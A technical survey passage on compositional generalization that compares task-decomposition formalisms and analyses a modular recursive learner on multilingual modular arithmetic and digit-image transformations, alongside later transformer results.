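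Mendez and Eaton redraw the graph with the functions as nodes too, so that a path runs from a task's input through several functions to its output. Their substantive assumption is that all tasks draw their functions from one common set F₁, …, F_k, since, as they point out, any function can be broken into a sequence of other functions. In one of their examples, the tasks are to count the cats in an image, locate the largest cat, locate the largest dog and count the dogs. The common set has a cat detector, a dog detector, a counter and a function that locates the largest item. Together, the first three tasks use all four functions, so a learner that found these functions could count dogs without training on that task.

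### A sum in Pig Latin, answered in Spanish

Chang and colleagues' multilingual test used five languages, including numerals, Spanish and Pig Latin. Pig Latin is a children's code that moves the opening consonants of an English word to the end and adds "ay", while words that open with a vowel just gain "way". In Pig Latin, 3 + 4 × 7 is "eethray usplay ourfay imestay evensay". The task is to give its value modulo 10 in Spanish, which is "uno". Here are two paths to the answer:

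| Step | Through numerals | Staying in Pig Latin |
|---|---|---|
| Start | eethray usplay ourfay imestay evensay | eethray usplay ourfay imestay evensay |
| 1 | 3 + 4 × 7 | eethray usplay eightway |
| 2 | 3 + 8 | oneway |
| 3 | 1 | uno |
| 4 | uno | |

Both paths are correct, but they require different skills from a learner that has never seen a Pig Latin question with a Spanish answer. The path through numerals requires translating Pig Latin to numerals, doing arithmetic in numerals, and translating numerals to Spanish, all of which other training tasks also require. The path that stays in Pig Latin ends by translating a Pig Latin word into Spanish, which is the pairing that training left out. An undivided network has to learn something like the direct edge from the whole question to "uno", but the training data has no examples of this pairing to teach it.

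The trained learner took a third path that was not in the table. On a ten-term question in Pig Latin, some modules reduced parts of the expression to numerals and others reduced parts to English words, while the rest was still in Pig Latin. A last module then translated the final numeral into Spanish. In the small example, this would give "eethray usplay 8", then "1", then "uno". Such mixtures belong to none of the five languages, so the learner had added nodes that the experimenters had not drawn.

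### Families of tasks built from a fixed stock

A different approach is to give a rule that generates every task in the family. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) defines a compositional task family using M modules, of which each task uses at most K. A list z of M numbers between 0 and 1 describes each task by giving the strength of each module, with zero for modules the task does not use. A composition operator C turns z into a function f_z from inputs to outputs. A distribution over tasks and one over inputs complete the definition.

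The operator C must meet two conditions. First, different lists must give different functions, which rules out modules that have no effect. Second, the length of the shortest program that carries out C must grow more slowly than exponentially as K increases. This rules out a lookup table with a separate entry for every combination, so the tasks must have something in common.

Most of their experiments use an operator that adds up the chosen modules' weight matrices Θ_k to make a small network:

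f_z(x) = Ω · ReLU(Σ z_k Θ_k x)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is a final set of weights that all tasks share. Choosing exactly three of sixteen modules gives 560 selections. Each chosen module has one of six strengths, which raises the number of tasks to 120,960. The definition also covers less mathematical cases. For example, the modules could be objects and the operator a program that draws a chosen few in one scene.

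The parts here are ingredients that act at the same time, so they have no order, and the new-combination test is easy to set up by holding back some selections of modules. Redhardt and colleagues also state that every module must appear in at least one training selection and that, for the family in the formula, the modules must not fall into separate groups that no training selection combines.

A network with two hidden neurons, whose outputs Ω adds, shows why the second requirement matters. Module a sends x to the first neuron and −x to the second. ReLU keeps whichever is positive, so the module computes |x| on its own. Module b might do the same, or it might send −x to the first neuron and x to the second. Either way, it also computes |x| on its own. But when a and b combine at full strength, the result is 2|x| in the first case and 0 in the second. No number of examples of a and b used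 separately can distinguish the two cases.

Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, also start from a fixed stock but put the parts in order. A task is a list of T settings, θ₁ to θ_T, with D possible values for each. At step t, the learner produces an output y_t that depends on the input x, all the earlier outputs and the setting for that step:

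y_t ~ P_θt(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

The name "autoregressive" refers to this dependence on earlier outputs. With D possible settings at each of T steps, there are Dᵀ tasks. In one family of tasks, the input is a string of zeros and ones, and each setting is a plus or times sign, applied from left to right. For example, the settings (+, ×, +) on the input 1, 1, 1, 1 give the outputs 2, 2 and 3.

Abedsoltan and colleagues used this structure to prove how many training tasks are enough. If D ln(100DT) tasks are picked at random, a suitable learner can handle any task in the class with at least 98% probability. For ten-term expressions with three operators, evaluated strictly from left to right, D is 3 and T is 9, so training on 24 tasks would be enough to cover all 19,683.

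After n random tasks, the probability that a particular setting has never appeared at a particular step is (1 − 1/D)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−n/D). With n = D ln(100DT), this is at most 1/(100DT). There are DT pairs of setting and step, so the chance that at least one pair has never appeared is at most 1%.

The theorem assumes that the learner gets unlimited examples of each training task with the intermediate outputs written out, along with some worked examples of the new task. It also assumes that different settings produce detectably different outputs. It proves that a suitable learning procedure exists, but not that gradient descent will find the same solution.

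The formalism also treats multiplication at step 2 and multiplication at step 3 as separate settings, so what is learned about one need not carry over to the other. It has no setting for step T + 1. It is therefore a good basis for tests on new combinations, but it can express tests on longer combinations only with the added assumption that the steps share settings.

### Steps that depend on one another

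*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a task by a dependency graph. Each node is one use of a skill, which is a function from inputs to outputs, such as inserting a number into a sorted structure. An edge from node u to node v means that v needs u's output. A node's input combines the outputs it depends on with local information from the task, such as which number to insert next. The graph has no loops, and its one final node gives the answer. Tasks share structure when their nodes draw on the same set of skills.

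He and colleagues distinguish three levels of composition. The arithmetic examples here are modulo 10:

| Level | Shape of the graph | Example | Added difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-skill chain | A line of nodes with the same skill | 3 + 4 + 6 + 2 | Staying correct over many steps |
| Multi-skill chain | A line of nodes with different skills | 3 + 4 × 7 | Switching between skills |
| Branch-and-merge graph | Lines that split or join | 3 × 4 + 7 × 2 | Bringing together results from separate branches |

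A chain has only one possible order. In the last example, either multiplication can come first, as long as both come before the addition. A written solution follows one of the orders in which every step comes after the steps it depends on.

In the compositional problem graph, one path for the same calculation runs from 3 × 4 + 7 × 2 through 2 + 7 × 2 to 2 + 4 and then 6, while another goes through 3 × 4 + 4. Each node holds the whole unfinished expression, so choosing which product to compute first means choosing a path. The dependency graph shows the calculation once, without specifying which product comes first. This describes a problem with independent parts better, but it doesn't show what the learner has to keep track of while it works on one part.

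Chains of a single skill are the cleanest test of longer combinations, because a longer chain only adds repetitions. To test new combinations, the experimenter can hold back a transition between two skills, or a pattern of merging, while keeping the number of nodes the same. He et al. used the three levels to test whether language models trained on separate skills can combine them.

### Parts that take time

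In reinforcement learning, the shared part is often a stretch of behaviour. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, call such a stretch an option and define it by an initiation set I, which lists the states in which the option can start; a policy π, which selects actions while it runs; and a termination condition β, which gives the probability of stopping in each state. An option for opening a door could start wherever there is a door. Its policy would reach for, grasp and turn the knob, and the option would stop once the door was open. An ordinary action is an option that always lasts one step.

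Two options a and b can be combined into a new option ab, which runs a until it stops and then runs b. If a stops in a state where b can't start, ab skips b. More usefully, a higher-level policy can choose a new option each time one ends, much as Chang and colleagues' controller chooses modules.

Sutton and colleagues illustrated this with a grid of four rooms and eight options, two per room, each leading to one of the room's exits. When the goal was in a doorway, planning with these options produced a complete best plan after two rounds of calculation, while planning with single steps gave accurate values only for squares within two steps of the goal. But options that suit one family of tasks can be insufficient for a closely related task. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the eight options alone could never reach it, so the planner needed single steps as well.

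Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, arranges the parts of a task in a hierarchy of subtasks. Each subtask has a test for when it is over, a set of actions or other subtasks it may call, and a pseudo-reward that scores the states in which it can end. The task graph has an arrow from each subtask to every action or subtask it may call.

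In Dietterich's example, a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid has to collect a passenger from one of four places and deliver them to one of the same four. The main task calls Get and Put. Both call Navigate, which appears once in the graph and calls the four movements. Get also calls the pick-up action, and Put also calls the put-down action. The whole problem has 500 states, but Navigate needs only the taxi's square and its target, which have 100 combinations.

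MAXQ splits the expected reward in the same way. The value of calling subtask a within task i is the reward collected during a plus the reward for completing i afterwards:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

The taxi loses 1 point for every action and earns 20 for a delivery. If it is five moves from the passenger, who is seven moves from the destination, Get alone is worth −6 (five moves and a pick-up). The rest of the task is worth −8 + 20 = 12, so the total value of calling Get is −6 + 12 = 6. Whatever the taxi learns about Navigate during Get also applies during Put.

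This efficiency depends on a programmer supplying the hierarchy. Dietterich warns that a poor hierarchy can make the best behaviour impossible. Even with a reasonable one, learning each subtask well may not give the best overall result. For example, an agent learning the subtask "leave the room" might use the nearest door when the further one gives a shorter route to the goal.

### What each formalism can express

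| Formalism | Order of parts | Length | Repetition | Branching or parallel parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional problem graph | Set by the path | Any | One module can serve many edges | Only as alternative paths |
| Compositional task family | None | At most K parts | Each module appears at most once | All parts act together |
| Dependency graph | Free where steps are independent | Any finite number | One skill can label many nodes | Both |
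| Autoregressive class | Fixed | Exactly T steps | Each step has its own settings | A step can use any earlier result |
| Options | Chosen while acting | Any | Any option can run again | One option acts at a time |
| MAXQ task graph | Chosen while acting | Any | Any subtask can run again | One subtask acts at a time |

Some of these can express true recursion, in which a procedure calls itself, better than others. For example, a rule for evaluating brackets can evaluate 2 × (3 + (4 × 7)) by applying itself to the inner brackets. MAXQ can't contain such a rule because its task graph must have no cycles. *Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* (2016) explains that this restriction is there to avoid infinite recursion. A dependency graph can represent any particular expression by unrolling it into enough nodes, but no single finite graph covers every depth. In the compositional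 problem graph, a learner can get the effect of recursion for arithmetic by applying the same module to its own output until only one term remains.

Options and MAXQ have trouble with parts of a task that happen at the same time. Mendez and Eaton describe a family of robot tasks in which the arm, the objective, the obstacle and the object can all vary. At every moment the robot has to find a grip, avoid the obstacle, plan its movement and drive its particular joints, so it can't do these one after another like "go to the door" and "open the door". They call this functional composition, as opposed to temporal composition. A dependency graph within each time step describes it better than a sequence of options.

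All six formalisms allow a new-combination test. For the taxi, an experimenter could train on twelve of the sixteen pairs of starting place and destination and test on the other four. The longer-combination test is more restrictive. In a compositional task family, it can only mean combining more ingredients at once, such as training on up to two modules and testing on three. With options or MAXQ, a longer task could have the taxi carry two passengers in turn. Get, Put and Navigate would stay the same, but the main task would have to learn to call Get and Put twice. If the taxi failed, the experimenter could check whether the subtasks or the choice between them caused the failure.

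### One task, many decompositions

All these definitions start from a set of parts, but the parts of a task aren't given in advance. The Pig Latin sum had several correct paths, and Chang and colleagues say that a problem can be solved in many ways. The choice of parts can greatly change how hard a task appears.

Abedsoltan and colleagues use the example of parity tasks, in which the learner sees a string of d bits and reports whether an odd number of the bits at k secret positions are 1. Each choice of positions is a different task. If each task is written as a single step, the family with 15 bits and 7 secret positions has T = 1 and D = 6,435, one value for each task. The theorem then requires about 86,000 random draws, many more than the number of tasks, so it does not guarantee any transfer. If each task is written as a running parity that takes in one secret position at a time, the same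 family has T = 7 and D = 15, and about 139 training tasks are enough. For the input 10110 with secret positions 1, 3 and 4, the running parities are 1, 0 and 1. The two versions have the same final answers and differ only in whether the learner also gets the intermediate ones.

Even the type of composition can depend on how finely a researcher divides the task. *STaD* (2026) labels the steps of test problems with skills at several levels of detail. At one level, a meeting-scheduling problem uses the same skill four times: listing the possible slots under constraints. At a finer level, one step finds where time intervals overlap, two count slots, and one formats the answer as required. By He and colleagues' definitions, the first description involves repeating one skill, while the second involves switching between three. If a model fails on this problem, one researcher could report trouble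 with repetition and another trouble with combining skills.

Mendez and Eaton suggest choosing the graph with the fewest nodes, so that tasks share as much as possible. This gives a useful decomposition only if there is a limit on what one node can compute. In arithmetic, where the input already contains the operators, one node that evaluates every expression would solve all the tasks, which is the same as using a single learner. Redhardt and colleagues' limit on program length rules out lookup tables, but it doesn't determine a unique set of parts either.

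A stronger answer would be a proof that the data determine the parts. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026) gives such a proof for how tasks are arranged over time, allowing them to appear, disappear and interleave. It criticises an earlier method, which splits behaviour into parts by factorising a matrix, because nothing guarantees that those parts are the true ones. Proofs like this need assumptions about how the data arose and cover only the structure those assumptions describe.

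Experimenters usually avoid the difficulty by generating the tasks themselves. In their image test, Chang and colleagues scaled, rotated and shifted pictures of digits, always in that order, because some transformations give the same result in either order. Each image therefore had a known sequence of steps. But a digit that has been enlarged and then shifted left can be restored by shifting it right and shrinking it, or by shrinking it first and then shifting it right by a shorter distance. Their learner sometimes undid the steps in a different order from the one this sequence implied and still got the digit right. Chang and colleagues describe the ideal learner as one that recovers the original subproblems exactly, but this result suggests that transfer doesn't require an exact match.

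Redhardt and colleagues acknowledge that the process behind real data is mostly unknown, so it is unclear which training sets would support compositional generalization on it. For a collection of web pages or medical records, nobody can list all the modules and check that each one appears. A failure on such data could therefore come from missing modules, missing pairings of modules, or the learner, and none of the formalisms can separate these causes without a decomposition of the data into modules.

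### Features without procedures

Tasks can have a lot in common without having parts that can be recombined to solve a new task. The diseases in the hospital example all depended on the same five weighted sums of a patient's measurements. In a compositional problem graph, they would share one edge from the measurements to the five sums, followed by a separate edge for each disease. Sharing the first edge saves a lot of data, but the 101st disease still needs its own final edge, so no combination of existing edges can solve it.

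In the cats and dogs example, each detector works with each question, so the four functions can be combined into a task that never occurred in training. The hospital's final predictors cannot be recombined in this way, because each one gives the answer to one task and nothing takes its output as input. Chang and colleagues present the problem graph as broadly applicable, and count reconstructing an image and predicting an action as related problems because both can begin by turning the image into the same internal representation. Sharing that step helps, but the theory of shared representations already covers this kind of benefit. A new-combination test needs at least two parts that can each occur with more than one partner, and a longer-combination test needs outputs that can serve as inputs to further steps. If a family of tasks has neither, a learner with a shared first stage and separate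 predictors may already be using all the structure there is.

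## Does a learner built from recombinable modules go further?

Chang and colleagues first tested the compositional recursive learner, their alternative to undivided networks, on arithmetic expressions. These have parts that a learner can recombine, because any operator can follow any other and the result of one step can be an input to the next. When data were scarce, the compositional recursive learner did much better on harder problems than the comparison networks. But the researchers also built a good deal of knowledge about arithmetic into its design, so the modules may not account for all of its advantage.

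### How the learner solves a problem

The learner keeps a current version of the problem, called the state, and rewrites it until only the answer is left. At first the state is the question itself, with one list of 66 numbers per word. Each number stands for a symbol: ten digits and three operators in each of five languages (numerals, English, reversed English, Spanish and Pig Latin), plus a stop symbol. The list for a word in the question has a 1 for that word and 0 everywhere else. The learner then repeats a cycle:

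1. The controller, a recurrent network, reads the whole state and the name of the language required for the answer. It chooses to reduce, to translate or to stop.
2. If it reduces, it also picks a reducer and a place in the expression. A reducer is a small two-layer network that turns three neighbouring symbols into one. If it translates, it picks a translator, which is a single grid of weights that converts every symbol in the expression in the same way.
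3. The evaluator runs the chosen module and puts the result in place of the old symbols, which gives the next state.
4. The controller reads the new state and chooses again. When it picks the stop action, called HALT, the current state becomes the answer.

On 3 + 4 × 7, a controller that starts with 3 + 4 gets 7 × 7 and then the wrong answer, 9 (modulo 10). The controller therefore has to learn the order of operations.

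After the last step the controller receives a reward:

reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − 0.01 × (number of steps)

Each step carries a penalty of 0.01. A five-term question takes at least four reductions, so the learner can earn a reward of at most 0.96, or 0.95 if it also translates the result at the end. Chang and colleagues also tried penalties of 1, 0.1 and 0.001, and chose 0.01 to balance accuracy and computing time. With a penalty of 1, a single step would cancel the whole reward. The chosen penalty suits only short problems, since a 100-term expression takes at least 99 reductions and could earn no more than 0.01.

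### Two kinds of learning at once

The controller and the modules need different training methods. A reducer outputs a probability for every symbol, for example 0.9 for "8" and a little for each of the others. A small change in its weights shifts these probabilities slightly, which in turn changes the outputs of the later modules and the final answer. Backpropagation can therefore pass the final error back through the chain of modules. The controller makes a discrete choice between modules, so there is no gradient to follow. Chang and colleagues train it with proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update changes the controller's choices.

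No example shows the controller which module to use or a module what to output, so both learn only from whether the last symbol is right. They also affect each other's training. The controller's choices determine which examples each module learns from, and the modules' current abilities determine which choices earn a reward. When a module changes, what the controller has learned about it can become outdated.

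All the reducers have the same design, and Chang and colleagues attribute the differences that develop between them to their random starting weights. Suppose reducer A initially gives the right sum slightly more often than reducer B. The controller gets slightly more reward by sending sums to A, so it sends more of them, and A improves further with the extra practice. Small initial differences can grow in this way until the reducers specialise, although nothing in the procedure requires one reducer per operator.

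### What the modules don't receive, and why training starts short

Only the controller receives the name of the target language. A reducer that also received it could learn a separate rule for each combination of question and answer language, and would then have no rule for combinations left out of training. Without the name, a reducer has to produce output that is useful for any target. The three-symbol window similarly discourages separate rules for each expression length, because the window doesn't show whether its symbols come from a two-term expression or a 100-term one.

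Chang's (2023) thesis, *Neural Software Abstractions*, explains this more generally. A function that can read only part of its input can't depend on the rest, so it still works when the rest takes values that never occurred in training. The designer makes a reducer ignore the rest of the expression, and the reducer learns in training what to do with its three symbols.

Training uses a curriculum, starting with two-term expressions and adding a longer length every 100,000 attempts while keeping the shorter ones. A rough calculation shows why this helps. A two-term expression has only one window of three symbols. A five-term expression has seven, of which four contain a number, an operator and a number in that order. A controller that picked windows at random would choose a suitable one at all four steps with probability 4/7 × 3/5 × 2/3 × 1, or about 23%. With ten terms the probability is about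 1%, even before counting the choice of module and the order of operations. The controller learns very little from such a rare reward, but modules that already handle short expressions make long ones much easier.

Other work supports starting with short problems, with some qualifications. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, a theoretical paper, shows that splitting long step-by-step computations into short ones, learning those and combining the solutions can take far less data than learning the long ones directly. But in one of its settings, the learner gets feedback on intermediate steps, which Chang and colleagues' learner never got. *On Learning Interpreted Languages with Recurrent Models* (2022) found that ordinary recurrent networks could learn to interpret new combinations of words, but only with a well-paced curriculum, a lot of data and phrases that combine from left to right.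 In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the curriculum helped the modular learner but not the recurrent network.

### Arithmetic in five languages

The main experiment used 46,200 training examples: 4,200 two-term expressions and 14,000 at each length from three to five terms. Five question languages and five answer languages make 25 pairs. Training covered 20 of them, with each question language paired with four answer languages and each answer language with four question languages. The tests used the other five pairs, first with five-term expressions and then with ten-term ones. The first therefore tested only new language pairs, while the second also doubled the longest training length.

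The comparison network was a recurrent network that read the question and produced the answer directly. The modular learner did much better on the ten-term test, which the recurrent network failed even with ten times as much data. Pretraining the recurrent network on related tasks in the same domain didn't help. The gap was less clear at five terms. According to a 2019 reader's note on the paper, the two learners had similar accuracy there, though the modular one usually needed fewer examples or less training. The note also says that the modular learner's results varied much more between runs. Chang and colleagues ran each version six times.

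The modular learner's success also came late, becoming apparent only about a million iterations after the longest training expressions were introduced. An experimenter who had stopped once the learner got the training answers right could have concluded that it didn't generalize.

Chang and colleagues then tested expressions of up to 100 terms, twenty times the longest in training. Accuracy at 100 terms was about 60%, compared with 10% for guessing. If each of the 99 reductions had the same independent chance of failing, and any failure made the answer wrong, 60% overall would correspond to about 99.5% accuracy per reduction. So the learner could repeat a nearly reliable reduction, but it could not correct its mistakes.

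### Following one solution

Chang and colleagues published every step of the learner's solution to the ten-term Pig Latin question described earlier, which required an answer in Spanish. In numerals, the question is 0 − 6 + 1 + 7 × 3 × 6 − 3 + 7 − 7 × 7.

| Step | Symbols replaced | Result | Language of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 7 | nine | English |
| 2 | 3 × 6 | 8 | numerals |
| 3 | 7 × 8 | 6 | numerals |
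| 4 | 1 + 6 | seven | English |
| 5 | 0 − 6 | 4 | numerals |
| 6 | 7 − 3 | 4 | numerals |
| 7 | 4 + 4 | 8 | numerals |
| 8 | 8 + 7 | 5 | numerals |
| 9 | 5 − 9 | 6 | numerals |
| 10 | 6 | seis | Spanish |

The controller did all three multiplications first, then the sums in a valid order that wasn't left to right. Step 4, for example, added 1 and 6 before anything to their left, which is safe because the sign in front of the 1 is a plus. Step 3 multiplied a Pig Latin seven by a numeral 8 that an earlier module had produced, so the reducers could take inputs in mixed languages. Most modules specialised in an output language and accepted any input, whereas Chang and colleagues had expected modules specific to one pair of languages.

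One recorded failure comes from a simpler experiment with numerals only, in which training used expressions of two to ten terms and the test used twenty. One question contained 6 − 3 × 5 × 3. The controller reduced 6 − 3 to 3 before the multiplications, which changed the value of that part from 1 to 5 (modulo 10), and the final answer was 4 instead of 0. The expression still had 14 terms at that point, more than any in training. Earlier, a reducer had wrongly computed 3 × 4 as 4, but this did not affect the answer because the product was later multiplied by zero.

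In the same record, the controller chose HALT about ten times while several terms remained. These choices had no effect because Chang and colleagues had made a premature HALT do nothing. Without that rule, the learner would have stopped with an unfinished expression. The final accuracies therefore overstate the learner's ability to decide when a problem is finished.

### Digits that someone has moved, turned and resized

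In the second experiment, the steps weren't visible in the input. Chang and colleagues placed images of handwritten digits on a larger black background and scaled them, rotated them by 45 degrees or shifted them towards an edge. Every learner could use a classifier trained on the ordinary images. The modular learner had to undo the changes, one module at a time, until the classifier could recognise the digit.

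Of the 20 ways to combine two changes, 16 were used for training, two for validation and two for testing. All 16 combinations of three changes were used only for testing. Each module could do only one thing: rotate the image, rescale it, shift it or leave it unchanged. At the start of training, every module left the image unchanged. Training also used a curriculum that increased the size of the shifts gradually, because large shifts otherwise made learning unstable.

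The modular learner had two competitors. One was the classifier itself, a convolutional network (a standard design for images), which continued training on the distorted images. The other was a spatial transformer, a network that computes one geometric correction for each image and passes the result to the classifier. Each learner came first on a different test:

| Test | Best learner |
|---|---|
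| Pairs of changes from training | Convolutional network |
| New pairs of changes | Spatial transformer |
| Three changes | Modular learner |

On three changes, both competitors scored less than a third as high as the modular learner. Chang and colleagues put its advantage there at about 40%. If they mean percentage points, the modular learner got less than 60% right, so it was far from solving the problem. The new-pair test covers only two combinations, so it is weak evidence either way, but it does not support the idea that modules are needed for new combinations.

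The spatial transformer failed on three changes because training on pairs of changes didn't lead it to compute the right correction for triples. One correction could have undone all three changes at once, because scaling, rotating and shifting an image, in any order, amounts to a single transformation specified by six numbers, and the spatial transformer outputs those six numbers.

The modular learner also had help that is hard to justify as part of a general method. Chang and colleagues stopped it after two modules when an image had two changes and after three when it had three, whereas a learner in a realistic setting would have to work out the number of steps itself. The hand-chosen module types also gave it information about which kinds of changes to expect, although the trained modules didn't always keep to their types. The module restricted to rotation, for example, sometimes rescaled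 images.

### Which parts of the design matter

Chang and colleagues removed or fixed parts of the arithmetic learner to see what each contributed.

| Version | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written controller, learned modules | Numerals, up to 20 terms | Generalized |
| Hand-written modules, learned controller | Numerals, up to 20 terms | Generalized |
| No curriculum | New language pairs, 5 and 10 terms | Worse than with a curriculum |
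| Four reducers, no translators | New language pairs, longer expressions | Failed |
| Four reducers, five translators | New language pairs, longer expressions | Some runs reached 100% |
| One or three reducers, five or eight translators | New language pairs, longer expressions | Similar in all cases |

The first two versions had to learn only half of the solution, while the full learner had to learn both halves. The full learner still generalized, which is an achievement because earlier systems had usually been given one half. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier recursive system extrapolated more accurately, but that system had hard-coded operations and learned from examples of every intermediate step.

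The version without translators failed because Pig Latin questions appeared in training with only four answer languages, and each of the four reducers could specialise in turning Pig Latin into one of them. This is enough to answer every training question, but none of the reducers produces an answer in Spanish, the fifth language. A learner made of modules can therefore memorise pairings just as an undivided network can, if the modules are the wrong ones.

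Adding translators prevented this, even though the learner didn't need them to fit the training data. The version with translators also learned slightly faster. Chang and colleagues suggest that a solution that passes through a familiar language may be easier to find during training than four reducers that each handle every source language separately.

The last row of the table shows that a learner with a single reducer extrapolated about as well as a learner with three. The single reducer is one undivided network that handles all the arithmetic, whatever the operator or the language. A separate module for each operation therefore seems to matter less than a small operation that the controller can apply anywhere in an expression, as often as necessary.

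### How strong the comparison is

With numerals only, the undivided recurrent network also succeeded once it had enough data. The modular learner trained on about 6,000 expressions of two to ten terms and solved about 80% of twenty-term expressions. The undivided network overfitted on the same data, but with ten times as many examples it generalized to new ten-term expressions and extrapolated to twenty terms, even though it had seen only about one in 3.5 billion of the possible expressions. The benefit of the modular design on this task was that it needed a tenth as much data. The multilingual ten-term test was the only one where ten times the data didn't close the gap, and Chang and colleagues didn't report results for a hundred times the data.

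The two learners also started with different information. A reducer's window is exactly as wide as one arithmetic operation, and a translator treats every symbol alike, which suits word-for-word translation. The undivided network had to learn both patterns from examples. The comparison therefore tests modules together with these built-in assumptions against a network with neither. Giving the undivided network a comparable bias towards local steps would have separated the effect of the modules from that of the assumptions.

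Chang and colleagues acknowledge most of the remaining problems. They say that joint training of the controller and the modules is tricky to tune, and that finding the decomposition without a curriculum or hand-chosen module types is a major challenge. The learner also applies its modules one after another, so it can't solve independent parts of a problem separately and then combine the results. In the 2019 note, the reader added that the paper left out details needed to reimplement it, and warned that in the image task the controller could settle on using a single module for everything.

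Chang later worked on the tuning problem by removing the central controller. In the thesis, each possible action has its own small network, which bids for the right to act on the current state. The winner then sells the resulting state in the next auction. In these Vickrey auctions, the best strategy is to bid the state's true value, so each network can learn its own value without adjusting to the others. This makes it easier to change one choice without disturbing the rest, but the designer still supplies the list of actions.

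### What newer networks do on similar arithmetic

The recurrent baseline dates from 2018, and later results show that undivided networks don't always share its failures. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues trained networks on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of 41 to 500. Plain recurrent networks scored 100% on arithmetic modulo 5 without brackets. They had unlimited fresh training examples, and the score is the best of ten random starts, so the result shows what such a network can learn, not how much data it needs.

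Brackets matter so much because deeper nesting requires more memory. Without brackets, a network that reads from left to right needs to store only the total so far and the product it is currently building. For 3 + 4 × 7 in arithmetic modulo 10, the total and product are 0 and 3 after the 3, 3 and 4 after the 4, and 3 and 8 (28 modulo 10) after the 7. Adding the final pair gives 11, which is 1 modulo 10. There are only 100 such pairs, so a memory of fixed size is enough for an expression of any length. Each open bracket, however, interrupts a calculation that the network has to store and return to. Delétang and colleagues found that plain recurrent networks failed with brackets, while a recurrent network with a stack (a memory that returns the most recent item first) succeeded.

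Transformers did badly on expressions with and without brackets. Delétang and colleagues suspect the cause is how transformers keep track of positions, because longer inputs produce values that never occurred in training. Changing the design can help a great deal. *The Neural Data Router* (2021) describes a transformer with extra control over which information moves at each step. It generalized to more deeply nested expressions in modulo-10 arithmetic, while the other networks in that study didn't.

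In the newest and starkest comparison, *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026), Ito, Puri and colleagues trained networks on expressions with one or two levels of brackets. Transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly fitted these expressions, but their accuracy fell to between 10% and 23% at three levels. A specially structured transformer with only 924 parameters was right every time up to 30 levels.

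| Source | Learner | Training | Test | Accuracy (chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delétang and colleagues | Plain recurrent network, no brackets | Up to 40 symbols | 41–500 symbols | 100% (20%) |
| Delétang and colleagues | Transformer, no brackets | Up to 40 symbols | 41–500 symbols | 24% (20%) |
| Delétang and colleagues | Plain recurrent network, brackets | Up to 40 symbols | 41–500 symbols | 41% (20%) |
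| Delétang and colleagues | Recurrent network with a stack, brackets | Up to 40 symbols | 41–500 symbols | 96% (20%) |
| *The Neural Data Router* | Modified transformer, brackets | Up to 5 levels | 7–8 levels | 98% (10%) |
| Ito and colleagues | Standard looped transformers, brackets | 1–2 levels | 3 levels | 10–23% (10%) |
| Ito and colleagues | Structured transformer, brackets | 1–2 levels | 3–30 levels | 100% (10%) |

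The structured transformer works much like Chang and colleagues' learner with the controller's job built in. It counts brackets to find the innermost groups, evaluates each one, replaces it with the result, and repeats until no brackets are left. It has no separate modules for different operations, which is consistent with the earlier finding that one reducer did as well as three. But it handles a narrower range of problems. Every operation must have its own brackets, so the network never has to learn that multiplication comes before addition. Its correctness proof also assumes that the order of the numbers within a bracket doesn't matter, which rules out subtraction. Chang and colleagues' controller had to learn to handle both.

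Other modular systems have gained from more supervision. In *Learning neuro-symbolic convergent term rewriting systems*, Petruzzellis, Testolin and Sperduti (2025) built a system with a selector that finds the next part of a formula to simplify, a solver that simplifies it, and a combiner that puts the result back. They trained it on formulas with one to three levels of nesting. On deeper ones, it beat the Neural Data Router, which did much worse than in its original tests, with fewer and simpler training examples. It also beat GPT-4o and mostly matched or beat o1-preview, both language models from 2024, though o1-preview did better on some arithmetic and algebra. But Petruzzellis and colleagues trained the modules on intermediate steps and chose between versions of the system using formulas with four to six levels, so it had far more guidance than Chang and colleagues' learner.

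A network that isn't divided into modules can also gain from related tasks. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), transformers trained only on addition failed on numbers longer than those in training, but transformers also trained on longer examples of related tasks could add longer numbers, often up to the length of the related task. The results varied noticeably with the random initialization, so training doesn't reliably produce this transfer.

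### Beyond arithmetic

Chang's thesis includes a test outside arithmetic that better isolates the value of splitting up a problem than the 2018 experiments did. The learner received only images. It learned from 5,000 recorded sequences of four moving objects, then had to rearrange four to seven objects to match a goal image. It separated each image into objects, and divided each object's features into those that stay the same, such as colour, and those that an action changes, such as position. It also recorded how a single object's position can change.

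In the simpler of two simulated settings, this learner made 94% of the required changes with four objects and 89% with seven. An otherwise similar version that recorded changes to the whole scene at once made 7% with four objects, about the same as random actions. Another method that kept the objects separate but planned by predicting the results of many possible action sequences reached only 16%. Separating the objects was therefore not enough without a planning method that used the separation. In a more realistic setting with varied shapes, the first learner scored 64% with four objects and 41% with seven, while every other method stayed near zero.

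## Do modules specialise without being told how?

Chang and colleagues partly determined how their modules would specialise, through the width of the reducers' window and the hand-chosen types of image module. A learner without such help has to work out what its modules should do and, at the same time, when to use each one. Most experiments since 2018 have found that ordinary training does this badly, even on problems where one module per subproblem is the best solution.

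### How one module ends up with all the work

Suppose a learner must double a number in half of its training questions and copy it in the other half. It has two modules, A and B, each of which multiplies its input by a single adjustable weight. The best solution is a weight of 2 in one module and 1 in the other. A's weight starts at 0.5 and B's at 0.4. The input is always 1, so the right answers are 2 for doubling and 1 for copying. The controller sends each question to the module with the smaller current squared error on that kind of question, and each update moves a module's weight halfway towards the average right answer to the questions it received.

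| Updates | A's weight | A's error on doubling | A's error on copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Many | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

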